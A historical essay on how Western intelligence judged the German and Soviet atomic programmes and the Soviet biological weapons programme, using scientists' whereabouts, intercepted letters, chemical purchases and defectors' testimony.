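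Jones and the Americans drew opposite conclusions from the German journals. American censorship forbade articles on atomic physics and isotope separation, so when American scientists saw German colleagues publishing on those subjects, they concluded that the regime was allowing it to trick the Allies. Agents meanwhile sent many reports on German rockets, whose test flights people could see, but almost none on uranium. Houghton writes that the Americans took the scarcity of uranium reports as a sign of exceptional secrecy.

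An analyst who believes the deception theory can learn nothing from open papers. If a government with a bomb project would publish as freely as one without, the papers have a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot change the estimate. The deception would also have required Germany to give its enemies real research. The theory did not explain why so many physicists were still teaching, since a government can order a misleading article more easily than it can keep most of its physicists in lecture rooms while they build a bomb somewhere else.

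A better reason to doubt Peierls's inference was that it assumed a bomb would need many physicists and a huge industrial effort, and the Americans weren't sure that it would. Robert Oppenheimer warned that a German might find a way to separate isotopes "in his kitchen sink". General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, feared that the Nazis would make plutonium quickly and cheaply by exposing Jewish prisoners to levels of radiation that no American plant would permit. If either was right, Germany could have built a bomb while leaving many of its physicists in their university posts.

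Groves took charge of atomic intelligence in the autumn of 1943. Major Robert Furman was the Manhattan Project's chief of foreign intelligence, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Robert Furman and the Alsos Mission*. Oppenheimer gave him a watch list of leading German physicists and chemists and advised him to find out where they were and what they were doing. Furman also questioned Niels Bohr, who reached the United States that December and described a visit from Heisenberg more than two years earlier, in September 1941. Historians dispute what Heisenberg said. In a letter he wrote after the war but never sent, Bohr recalled a firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons.

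In January 1944 Groves sent Major Horace Calvert to London to turn the watch list into files on individual scientists. Calvert's team read German newspapers and physics journals and interviewed refugees and anti-Nazi scientists in neutral countries. He expected finding a few of the leading physicists to lead him to the others, because a project large enough to build a bomb would have brought them together. At first he could not account for most of them, including Heisenberg and Otto Hahn. By the time the Allied armies landed in France, he had recent addresses for a majority of them and for their laboratories and workshops.

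The Allies acted before they were certain. American bombers attacked the Norwegian heavy water plant in November 1943, and in February 1944 a saboteur sank the ferry carrying the plant's remaining heavy water, drowning civilian passengers. It was reasonable to keep searching for evidence, since false reassurance could have had serious consequences. But much of the American estimate of German progress still rested on fear of what German scientists could do.

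### Strasbourg and Farm Hall

Groves and his security chief, John Lansdale, created the Alsos mission to replace estimates with evidence. The team followed close behind the front line to question scientists and seize papers before anyone destroyed them. Groves and Lansdale disguised its purpose by having it investigate German science in general. Only one of the four scientists who went with it to Italy in December 1943 knew that its main target was a German atomic bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the people he was looking for, led a new scientific group that joined the mission for the invasion of France.

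In late November 1944 the Allies took Strasbourg, where Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues, had an office. *Piles of piles* (2020) reports that the letters and files Alsos found there gave addresses and telephone numbers for many of the uranium project's main institutes and identified its head as Walther Gerlach. They also showed how small and slow the work was. These papers provided the independent confirmation that the lecture lists lacked, because von Weizsäcker had not written his private papers for Allied readers.

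Houghton treats the discoveries of 1944 as decisive, but Peierls remembers that American concern "remained intense" afterwards. One physicist's files could not rule out a team he had never heard of. The Alsos mission continued into Germany, and the Allies detained ten leading physicists. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, the physicists spent six months from July 1945 at Farm Hall, the bugged house where Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima.

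Before Hiroshima, nobody in the German project had seriously calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Heisenberg's estimates had ranged from about 15 kilograms to many tons, and he worked out a sensible answer only at Farm Hall, in the week after the bomb fell. In a crash programme, the leading theorist would very probably have settled that figure early, because the engineers would have needed it first. Some of the other physicists consoled themselves that Germany would at least get credit for the first reactor, unaware that Enrico Fermi had built one in Chicago in 1942.

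### Who could have escaped notice

Peierls knew what a country looked like when it had mobilised its physicists, because Britain and America had moved physicists out of their universities to work on radar as well as the bomb. If many Germans had been missing from the lists, he would have had Flerov's problem of telling radar research from work on a bomb. But nearly all of them were present, so Germany had not moved large numbers to either, and the distinction hardly mattered.

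The lecture lists indicated the size of the German effort rather than its purpose. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945) Myths and Facts*, writes that the German army drafted Heisenberg and others in September 1939 to find out whether fission had military uses. Heisenberg reported that a bomb was possible in principle but would take too many years and too much industry, and the government dropped the idea in 1942. Gottstein is sympathetic to Heisenberg, but Peierls, who had less reason to be, also found this explanation convincing. For the first part of the war, Germany was investigating a weapon while most of its physicists taught as usual, so an analyst who concluded from the lecture lists that it had no interest in a bomb would have been wrong.

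Peierls's bomb work would have been hard to detect by his own method. A German analyst looking for him in 1941 would have found him at Birmingham, where he had been a professor since 1937 and he and Fuchs were working on the British bomb. Physicists can do a project's early theory in ordinary university offices, and the lists become informative once the project needs hundreds of people in new places.

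They would also have missed anyone who did not teach at a university. *SWU for You and Me* (2009) recounts that Manfred von Ardenne, a wealthy inventor of electronic devices, had a team working on separating uranium isotopes throughout the war. Kurt Diebner had a separate reactor laboratory. The Max Planck Society's *Uranprojekt Übersichten*, an archive guide to the people and institutions of the German project, has sections on government bodies and industry, whose staff need not have appeared in any lecture list. Neither von Ardenne nor Diebner came close to building a bomb. But if Oppenheimer's kitchen-sink method had existed, someone like von Ardenne could have used it without leaving a gap in the lecture lists in the *Physikalische Zeitschrift*.

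Showing that a project doesn't exist is harder than proving that it does, because the analyst has to look almost everywhere it could be instead of finding it once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hidden project exists, it is equally likely to be in any of the possible places, and the analyst would certainly recognise it if he examined the right one. If he examines half of the places and finds nothing, the chance falls only to a third. Examining 90% of them lowers it to about 9%, and examining 99% lowers it to about 1%. In practice the places are not equally likely, because a government would put its most secret project where outsiders are least able to look. Frank's worry about a ban on radio messages is an example of this problem.

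American intelligence was much less demanding about Japan and made no major effort to collect information there, partly because American physicists said that Japan had too few capable atomic scientists to build a bomb. Analysts also doubted that Japan had the uranium or the industry, and they had seen no sign of Japanese interest. The first three reasons had some merit, but the lack of signs was weak evidence because hardly anyone had looked for them.

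## German scientists in the Soviet atomic project, 1945 to 1958

The Soviet Union could not reach the ten German scientists held at Farm Hall, but it could reach many of Germany's other nuclear specialists and wanted them for its bomb project. Western intelligence services already knew these specialists' names and past work, so they treated the recruitment as a lead and tracked the recruits east. They took about two years to trace one group to the factory where the Soviet Union made uranium metal. They still expected the first Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came.

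### Physicists dressed as colonels

In March 1945 Lavrenty Beria proposed sending teams into Germany to look for atomic technology and the people who had created it. Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000), which draws on Soviet records and the Germans' memoirs, reports that close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists went, when the country's only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. Some, including Georgy Flerov, posed as colonels of the secret police.

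The main group reached Berlin on 3 May. A week later it visited the inventor Manfred von Ardenne, who agreed in writing to continue his research in the Soviet Union. On 21 May he flew to Moscow, supposedly to sign an agreement about a new institute. At the airfield an interpreter asked whether he had brought his children. In Berlin, soldiers started packing up his laboratory ten minutes after he left and filled about 750 boxes.

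The Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz had separated isotopes of neon by gaseous diffusion, in which gas passes through a porous barrier and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. He went to the Soviet Union willingly. Oleynikov writes that Hertz, von Ardenne and the chemist Peter Thiessen had decided in 1944 to go there after the war. Max Steenbeck, a director at the engineering company Siemens, was in a prison camp until he wrote to the secret police about his scientific background.

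Nikolaus Riehl was chief scientist of the Auer company, which had made uranium metal for the German project. He had moved west of Berlin, hoping the British or Americans would arrive before the Soviets. Flerov and a colleague found him in mid-May and asked him to come for a "few days" of discussions. By Riehl's account, he stayed ten years. American intelligence believed he had volunteered.

### Letters from Post Box 1037P

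British intelligence reported in June 1945 that Riehl had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues. Four days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the British added that Hertz had flown to Moscow. Henry Lowenhaupt worked on the search that followed, first in the Manhattan Project's intelligence section and then at the CIA. He describes it in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a 1967 article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

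By the end of 1945 the Allies knew that well over 100 technicians had gone to the Soviet Union for atomic work under a few good scientists. The Soviets were also hiring many hundreds of Germans for other programmes, so a chemist's move to Russia meant little by itself. His speciality and the identity of his recruiter were more informative. A "Colonel Kikoin" had persuaded Hertz to go. In 1949 a Soviet defector described meeting Isaak Kikoin, deputy director of a Moscow laboratory that separated isotopes by diffusion. Analysts realised that the colonel was in charge of Soviet research in Hertz's field.

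Early in 1946 the British and Americans began intercepting the scientists' letters home, which proved far more useful than trying to place agents in East German institutes. Most of the letters had the return address Post Box 1037P, Moscow, which identified the writers as members of the atomic programme but concealed where they lived. Then Riehl sent his former secretary a letter postmarked Elektrostal, a steel town about 60 kilometres east of Moscow.

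The Soviets flew the scientist Adolf Krebs to Moscow for a job interview without his consent. He turned the job down, returned to East Germany and fled to the West, where he reported that Riehl's group was making uranium in quantity at Elektrostal. He was one of four German scientists who defected in early 1947 after such interviews. From then on, Soviet officials censored the letters strictly and told East Germans nothing about their colleagues in Russia.

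In 1951, two years after the first Soviet bomb test, British analysts were looking for a group under Hans Born, who studied the biological effects of radiation. Censors had left descriptions of the weather in the group's letters. The analysts compared about a dozen of these with Soviet weather charts for the same days, and only one stretch of the Ural mountains matched them all. One letter writer had also described his journey there. He spent a day in a city with an underground railway, which could only be Moscow, and reached a large town two days later. From there he travelled five hours by train and two by bus. The analysts used railway timetables to trace this route to Kyshtym, near the reactor that had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. Returning prisoners later confirmed the location.

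### Calcium for Elektrostal

In December 1946 an engineer from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in East Germany, came forward in Berlin to report that the plant had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. He wrongly believed it was a "slowing agent" for making atomic explosives. Lowenhaupt explains in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* (1973) that he and his colleagues recognised the real purpose because they had studied Riehl's old employer, the Auer company. During the war Auer had used calcium to strip the oxygen from uranium oxide, leaving uranium metal.

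Next they checked whether the calcium could have a non-atomic use. The Soviet order was for 30 tons a month, so pure that the plant had to distil it. During the war, Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of 95% pure calcium, mostly for radio tubes, and non-atomic uses in the United States took only three to five tons a year. The Soviet specifications also set very low limits for elements such as boron, which absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. No ordinary industry needed that much calcium of that purity. The order was therefore much stronger evidence of an atomic project than any chemist's move.

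The destination was less clear. The engineer had named Zaporozhye, in Ukraine, and later reports mentioned Leningrad, Kiev and several other places. Riehl's postmark and Krebs's account made Elektrostal the best candidate. A source with access to the firm's records then provided a document showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. The British had already learned that uranium ore from Czechoslovakia was also going there. The evidence of these shipments confirmed the lead independently of anything the German scientists wrote or said.

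The analysts also used the calcium to estimate uranium production. Engineers at Bitterfeld had drawn up plans for a similar plant in the Soviet Union, which the analysts expected to produce about 25 tons of distilled calcium a month. In the better version of the process, which starts from uranium tetrafluoride, two atoms of calcium release one of uranium, so in theory a ton of calcium yields almost three tons of uranium. The American manufacturer Union Carbide helped the analysts judge the losses in practice. The analysts estimated production at 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, enough for large reactors making plutonium.

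By 1948 a British agent at Bitterfeld was supplying monthly box-by-box lists of shipments. The British and Americans planned to have him contaminate the calcium with boron, which absorbs neutrons. After the plant stopped distilling for a year, he refused because he feared being caught.

### The estimate and the test

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the official estimates over the same years. In October 1946 American analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted it could come before 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb. British intelligence had forecast January 1951.

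An American aircraft collected radioactive debris soon after the first Soviet nuclear test. The debris set off the detection system's 112th alert, and the first 111 had all had natural causes, according to Burr in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. Lowenhaupt claims some of the credit for the pursuit of the Germans, writing that its early results encouraged the Air Force to start watching for a test two years before anyone expected one.

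The calcium orders suggested a big programme, but the analysts put more trust in their estimates of Soviet uranium ore, which relied on prewar geological surveys. In June 1947 they calculated that the orders implied two large plutonium reactors, but objected that the Soviet Union didn't have enough uranium to run them. They estimated that it had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. By mid-1949 the Soviets had enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate of the probable uranium supply was 850 tons.

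Steury suggests that the analysts, most of them scientists, were more comfortable with geological data than with agents' reports. Lowenhaupt calls it hubris. A shortage of ore was a poor reason to expect a late first test, because it limits how many bombs a country can build much more than it delays the first one. The first Soviet production reactor needed about 150 tons of uranium to start, so even the 514 tons in the American estimate would have been plenty. Oleynikov reports that the search teams had brought back some 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany, which Igor Kurchatov believed had saved the project a year.

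The analysts' worst-case estimate was more accurate. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had just reached the stage the United States had reached in December 1942, when it started its first reactor. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after that, and the same pace would have given the Soviets one in January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". But Kurchatov's laboratory had started its first reactor on 25 December 1946. With that starting date, the same method would have given July 1949, a month before the actual test.

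In February 1947 Bitterfeld's Soviet customers replaced purity limits based on theory with more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt later concluded that the Soviets had learned the new limits from a working reactor, but at the time he and his colleagues attributed the change to a smaller experiment.

### What the Germans did not see

Houghton asks why American atomic intelligence did so much worse against the Soviet Union than it had against Germany. Part of the reason is that the famous physicists on the watch list in Germany had run the uranium project there, while the Germans whom analysts followed in the Soviet Union worked on parts of a project that other people ran.

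The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957), an assessment based on what the scientists said after their return, describes how the Soviets limited their role. The secret police had recruited about 400 German specialists for the atomic programme. Apparently none contributed directly to weapons design or plutonium production, and the Soviets kept them away from the production plants. Separate, all-Soviet teams worked on the same problems and received the Germans' results, but seldom shared their own.

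Riehl's group was the most useful to follow, because its uranium metal went into the reactors, but it had finished its basic work by the middle of 1946. Most of the others, including Hertz, von Ardenne and Steenbeck, were near Sukhumi on the Black Sea, where they studied ways of enriching uranium, though the first Soviet bomb used plutonium. An agent reported that the Sukhumi groups had done no work by early November 1945, because builders were still putting up their laboratories. That report was a poor guide to the progress of the whole project, since Kurchatov had a reactor running in Moscow just over a year later.

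Western analysts had the same gap in their knowledge of the Soviet search for ore. They knew that a German mining expert named Patzschke was prospecting near Tashkent, reportedly without success. But according to Steury, the Soviets were already exploiting usable deposits in the Urals by 1946, and Western intelligence had no direct evidence of these.

The leading Soviet physicists would have been better to follow than the Germans, and the West knew many of them from their prewar papers. But the West took years to identify where they worked. A newspaper clipping from 1944 gave a Moscow address for "Laboratory No. 2". The CIA later rearranged the 1951 Moscow telephone directory by number and street, and found several hundred people listed under the laboratory's three numbers, including Kurchatov, Flerov and Kikoin.

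The best evidence of a large programme came from following Riehl, and the analysts overruled it, so it would be unfair to blame the failed forecast mainly on the Germans. The analysts also gave no weight to Soviet wartime espionage, which the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, thinks saved the Soviets a year or two. Tracking the Germans could not reveal the date of the first reactor or the state of the weapon design. The intercepted letters gave the analysts hundreds of names and addresses, which they could easily have mistaken for knowledge of the whole project.

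The American public often heard exaggerated accounts of the German contribution. Oleynikov quotes a 1950s description of the Russians as backward people who owed their achievements mainly to captured Germans. The CIA secretly assessed that Riehl's group probably brought uranium metal production forward by 6 to 12 months. Oleynikov concludes that the Soviets didn't need German help to build a bomb but built one sooner with it.

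### Dragon Return

The British and Americans kept reading the letters after 1949, now mainly to decide which scientists to question when they came home. The US Army intercepted most of the mail and British analysts compared it. When several writers mentioned the same outbreak of scarlet fever, for example, the analysts could place them in the same settlement. According to *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr 2018), the British coined two code names that the Americans apparently adopted. Operation Dragon identified the scientists and tried to find out when they would return. Under Dragon Return, the British and Americans secretly encouraged those who had gone back to East Germany to defect.

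In the autumn of 1952 the Soviets took the German scientists at Sukhumi off all classified work and kept them there for about two and a half years so that their knowledge would go out of date. The scientists began to go home in March 1955. Hertz, von Ardenne and Steenbeck did not respond to Western approaches, but many of their subordinates did. Riehl defected as soon as he learned that he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize.

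Lowenhaupt was impressed by how much the returning scientists remembered. Former prisoners of war had already described a uranium enrichment plant they knew only as "Kefirstadt", after the fermented milk people drank there. The scientists identified it as Verkh-Neyvinsk, in the Urals. Their equations for gaseous diffusion looked oddly familiar, and someone who compared them with Klaus Fuchs's wartime papers found that the Germans had been using his work. Lowenhaupt adds that analysts could not have understood later spy-plane photographs of Soviet uranium plants without the scientists' help. The help was valuable, but it came almost six years after the test the analysts had been trying to predict.

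### Gernot Zippe and the centrifuge

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian with a degree from Vienna's Radium Institute, would have been easy to leave off a watch list because he had worked on radar and aircraft during the war and ended it as a Soviet prisoner. In the summer of 1946 the Soviets took him from a camp for prisoners with scientific degrees and sent him to Sukhumi, where he ran the experiments in Steenbeck's centrifuge group.

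A gas centrifuge spins a uranium compound so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall and the lighter ones, which contain the fissile uranium-235, stay nearer the centre. The Manhattan Project had abandoned centrifuges because its machines kept breaking down. Steenbeck's group developed a short, simple centrifuge that ran reliably.

The West first heard of the Germans' centrifuge work from a former prisoner named Kaiblinger, possibly a machinist, who had helped with the project. The CIA wrote up an interview with him in June 1955, and the report is reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). Kaiblinger supplied a diagram and a list of scientists that included Zippe, but he had seen little progress, and he passed on a colleague's view that industry would never use the method.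 As late as 1967, Lowenhaupt wrote that nobody had put the Germans' centrifuge work into practice, but the National Security Archive describes the Soviet centrifuge process as highly successful by the 1950s. Kaiblinger had apparently worked on it in the late 1940s, too early to see that success.

Zippe was free to leave in 1956. The Soviets didn't let him take any notes, but he later said, "I had it in my head". Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, a reprint of a 2004 New York Times article, reports that he attended a meeting in Amsterdam in 1957 and was astonished to find Western centrifuge research so far behind. Heinz Barwich, who had worked under Hertz, had dinner with American nuclear experts at an Amsterdam conference that year, probably the same one. He told them he had agreed with the Soviets to keep his knowledge secret. When they later tried to find out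 what he knew about gaseous diffusion, the conversation grew so tense that they had to change the subject. Zippe, by contrast, briefed the US Atomic Energy Commission in Washington in 1957 and rebuilt the centrifuge at the University of Virginia from 1958 to 1960.

American officials had wanted to learn about the Soviet programme, and they also acquired a technology whose spread was hard to control. Working from the Soviet design, a team of at most 15 people at Union Carbide built and ran a set of connected centrifuges within 15 months. The company warned in February 1960 that a small secret plant for making bomb material "would not be too difficult" to build. That year, according to the National Security Archive, the United States tried to persuade its European allies to keep new centrifuge research secret.

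Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands later founded Urenco, which enriched uranium with centrifuges on an industrial scale. In the mid-1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole blueprints from its Dutch plant. Pakistan used them to build a secret enrichment plant, and in the 1990s Khan passed the technology to Iran and North Korea. By 2012 at least twenty countries had built or acquired centrifuges, according to a history quoted in Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012).

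## Defectors from the Soviet biological weapons programme

Everyone already knew about the Soviet nuclear programme when German scientists came home from Sukhumi in 1955 and filled in the details. But Western governments spent the 1980s unable to prove that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. That changed in 1989, when the director of a Leningrad research institute asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. By then the Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons for about 60 years, the last 14 in breach of a treaty.

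### A weapons programme inside a drug industry

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and the treaty came into force in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or transfer biological weapons, but it allows defensive research and provides for no inspectors. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that Moscow began a massive expansion of its weapons work as it was signing the treaty.

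The fullest account of what followed is a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed many of the people involved. A review of it, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, puts the programme's total staff at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers. Figures for Biopreparat, the ostensibly civilian organisation that did much of the research, vary more. In PBS Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis, a British intelligence officer who studied the programme, speaks of some 50 establishments and tens of thousands of people over 25 years. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* mentions only several thousand scientists and technicians. The two figures may be compatible, since Davis seems to be counting everybody at Biopreparat, including its factory workers.

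Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the programme's expansion largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov apparently saw weapons as the quickest way to fund it. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote a memorandum urging the leadership to apply genetic engineering to weapons. He is said to have modelled it on a physicist's letter to Stalin about nuclear weapons. Zilinskas dates that letter to 1938, which is hard to believe because fission was discovered only that December. It sounds more like Georgy Flerov's letter of 1942.

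A top-secret 1971 decree gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. The current head of Ovchinnikov's old institute, who describes the work as "biosecurity", dates the main decrees to 1973, 1981 and 1985. Another decree, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the new laboratories a good civilian justification.

Biopreparat was officially a pharmaceutical business, but it took its orders from the 15th Directorate of the Ministry of Defence. The directorate hid behind a post office box number, as the atomic programme's German scientists had done. Biopreparat had four main research institutes and a production base at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Some of its other sites did only legitimate work. Its own factories made equipment for the rest of the organisation, so outsiders had fewer purchases to trace than the analysts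 who had once counted boxes of calcium from Bitterfeld.

Each secret activity had a cover story, which the staff called a "legend". *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) explains how the legends fitted together. A local official who got curious about a Biopreparat institute would be told that it did secret work on defence against germ attack. The Soviet Union did have a secret defensive programme, codenamed Problem 5, and it served as the legend for the offensive one, codenamed Ferment. Most of the scientists, engineers and technicians on Ferment did not know its purpose either, and the few who did needed a special clearance. Ferment had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because the Biological Weapons Convention was about to make it illegal.

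### What the West had before 1989

People had revealed parts of the older programme long before. In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the defence commissar, said in a speech that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to answer gas and germ attacks in kind on the aggressor's own soil. Western newspapers reported the speech, and his superiors thought it a gross indiscretion. During the Second World War German intelligence officers questioned Soviet prisoners who had worked in military laboratories, and in 1945 two of those officers passed what they had learned to the Americans. Some of it was wrong. They placed the Mikrob institute near Moscow, for example, but it was about 750 kilometres away in Saratov. Testimony from the 1940s also could not show whether the Soviet Union later complied with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

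The strongest sign after that date came from an accident, the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. According to the National Security Archive, a military biological weapons facility lay just upwind of the affected neighbourhood. Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat, while the CIA blamed weapons research. The meat story was not absurd, since anthrax also infects livestock. Even a leak from a military laboratory would not by itself have proved a treaty breach, because the treaty permits defensive work.

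Davis, who joined Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff in 1987, gives Sverdlovsk and events in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia as the reasons for suspicion in the 1980s. He doesn't mention émigré scientists or gaps in journal publications. By the mid to late 1980s, he says, he and his colleagues firmly believed in the existence of a substantial secret programme, but academic critics had cast doubt on the evidence, and no government wanted to accuse the Soviet Union without being sure.

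Publications would probably not have shown whether the Soviet programme was offensive. Zilinskas notes that Soviet journals did not identify the country's defensive work as defensive, although the treaty allowed such work. Scientists in the anti-plague institutes, which did most of it, published some of their results without stating their purpose. The Soviet Union kept so much secret that a purely defensive programme might have looked the same, although an analyst could have taken the omission as a sign of offensive work.

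Hiring was no better a guide to whether the Soviet Union was making biological weapons. A country would recruit microbiologists and build laboratories whether it was trying to catch up in genetics or making weapons. Since the Soviet Union was openly trying to catch up, any particular appointment must have been about as likely without a weapons programme as with one.

Western governments also had fewer people looking for signs of a biological weapons programme after President Nixon ended the American one in 1969. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that they transferred or retired their experts and closed intelligence desks. In 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous". Davis was right about the Soviet programme and is hard on those who doubted it. Still, the loss of specialists would help to explain why the few signs led nowhere, since it takes expertise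 to recognise an unusual microbiology institute.

Soviet officials meanwhile made the opposite mistake about the United States. Reporters watched the Americans destroy their stocks, and four Soviet officials toured the former weapons laboratories in August 1972. The Soviet health minister, who led them, complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told staff in the secret laboratories that America was still developing germ weapons. According to Zilinskas, it said the US government had closed its military sites and moved the work to universities and companies.

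No visit or publication could count against that theory, a defect it shared with the American belief that German physics papers were a wartime trick. Soviet readers may also have judged American journals by their own. In 1970 an American army journal printed an article speculating about weapons that would affect only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would nearly always have meant official approval. Zilinskas thinks the American article surely reached the general who ran the Soviet programme, and that he would have used such material against colleagues who wanted to shut the programme down.

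### Vladimir Pasechnik

Vladimir Pasechnik ran the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes. He defected in October 1989, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013). Zilinskas once gives the month as March, but this is probably a mistake, because Davis, who worked on the case, remembers the defection happening in the autumn. British intelligence checked Pasechnik's identity within a few hours of his arrival at the Paris embassy and then flew him to England.

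Davis was dismayed when he read the first message about Pasechnik's arrival. Analysts had until then argued about whether any Soviet programme would be tactical, for use on the battlefield, or strategic, for use against whole countries. The message showed that a large part of it was strategic. Over the following months Pasechnik described a network of institutes across the Soviet Union that had been working continuously since the early 1970s. Their work included research on making disease agents more effective as weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

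A single witness can invent a programme, as Curveball later did. The British had several protections against that. They could establish who Pasechnik was and what job he had held. Specialists from several fields questioned him over months, which would have made a technical fiction hard to sustain. The British could also compare his story with what they already knew, which Davis says was "quite a lot of the bones" but not the detail, above all about the weapons. They brought in the Americans almost at once. None of this independently confirmed his story, though. Analysts more readily believe an account that fits their suspicions, whether or not it is true, and nobody could check the new parts from London.

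Pasechnik's job also limited what he knew. Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made decisions or how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. He had never read Ovchinnikov's memorandum, for instance, and knew of it only through friends at the Academy of Sciences. He also defected while the programme was in decline. Mikhail Gorbachev had approved a secret decree in 1987 ordering its gradual reduction, and Davis says it was already short of money before the defection.

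In April 1990 President George Bush and Margaret Thatcher authorised a formal protest, which their ambassadors quietly delivered at the Foreign Ministry in Moscow. Davis describes the policy as an offer to settle the matter without attacking the Soviet Union in public. Pasechnik's name first appeared in the British press in January 1993, according to The Spectator (1993), which printed it, so for more than three years the two governments knew far more about the programme than their voters did.

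### Visits to four institutes

A small British and American team that included Davis spent two weeks in the Soviet Union in January 1991. It visited four supposedly civilian institutes, one in Leningrad, two south of Moscow and one at Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk. The hosts had known for months what the visitors suspected, and had cleaned the buildings and prepared explanations. During the visit, they made the team sit through long speeches and insisted on taking any photographs themselves.

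Some things were hard to hide. At the immunology institute, Davis noticed weapons on the wall of the guard room. At Obolensk, a much larger site, the team entered a dark steel chamber and asked for a light. The hosts said that the bulb was missing or the switch broken. When a colleague handed Davis a pocket torch, a Soviet official gripped his hand and held on for some minutes. The inside of the chamber's heavy door was covered in dents, which Davis took as evidence of tests with explosives. The hosts told him that the door had not fitted and workmen had hammered it. At Koltsovo, when the visitors asked about smallpox, their guides kept them in a room for about an hour while the guides telephoned for instructions.

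These incidents are stronger evidence together than separately, because the evasions clustered around the equipment and the virus that a weapons programme would have had to hide. Each incident alone could have an innocent explanation, since officials in a secretive country might panic over a torch, and expensive laboratories have guards. The team could recognise this pattern because Pasechnik's testimony had given them a reason to visit these institutes, out of all the microbiology laboratories in the Soviet Union, and some idea of what to expect there.

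The Soviets made a return visit late in 1991 and found American facilities, including one at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, that were rusting or had been taken over by others. The Americans answered detailed questions about their old programme. Davis believes that some of the visitors accepted what they saw. He assumes that others went home and argued that the United States could restart its programme within months, so Russia should keep something back.

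The best confirmation came from Boris Yeltsin, who took over from Gorbachev at the end of 1991. During a stop in Britain early in 1992, he told British leaders that he had discovered the weapons programme was still going on, that he would try to close it, and that he wanted its chiefs dismissed. Later that year he said publicly that the programme had violated the treaty. He also admitted that weapons research had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

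Yeltsin had an interest in blaming the previous government, but his admission damaged his own country and fitted both Pasechnik's account and what the visitors had seen. The admission did not lead to openness. General Kalinin, who ran Biopreparat, stayed in charge and was always too busy to meet Davis's colleagues. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials again claimed that the programme had been purely defensive. People who describe secret programmes from before 1992 still risk prison under Russian law.

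### Ken Alibek

Kanatjan Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, left for the United States in the autumn of 1992. He was an army colonel who had spent 17 years in Biopreparat, where he ran one of the largest production plants and rose to deputy director. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he says he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme.

*Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001) credits Alibek with confirming Pasechnik's account. The two men had worked for the same organisation and would have shared its rumours and misconceptions, so their accounts were not fully independent. But Pasechnik had worked in a research institute and Alibek in production and then at headquarters, and they first told their stories to different intelligence services three years apart. By the time Alibek arrived, Yeltsin had admitted that the programme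 existed. Alibek's account therefore mattered less as proof than for what he could add about the production plants and the organisation as a whole, which Pasechnik, as head of one institute, would have seen little of.

Some of his later claims are less certain. He has spoken of a "chimera" virus, which combined smallpox with material from another virus. Russian officials call this nonsense. Davis, who had no reason to protect them, would not vouch for it either. When an interviewer asked him about the evidence, he said only that every weapons programme has people working on ideas for the future and that this one was "probably at the edge". Zilinskas is more willing to believe that the programme did work of this general kind. The disagreement seems to be over how far the research got, which is difficult to judge without documents or samples.

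Statements by former Biopreparat staff about war plans deserve still more caution. Leitenberg and Zilinskas always asked the people they interviewed how the Soviet Union meant to use the weapons. None of the interviewees had the clearance to know. They repeated what they had heard from military colleagues, and many said the target would have been China. That may be right, but it is hearsay, even when it comes from senior staff.

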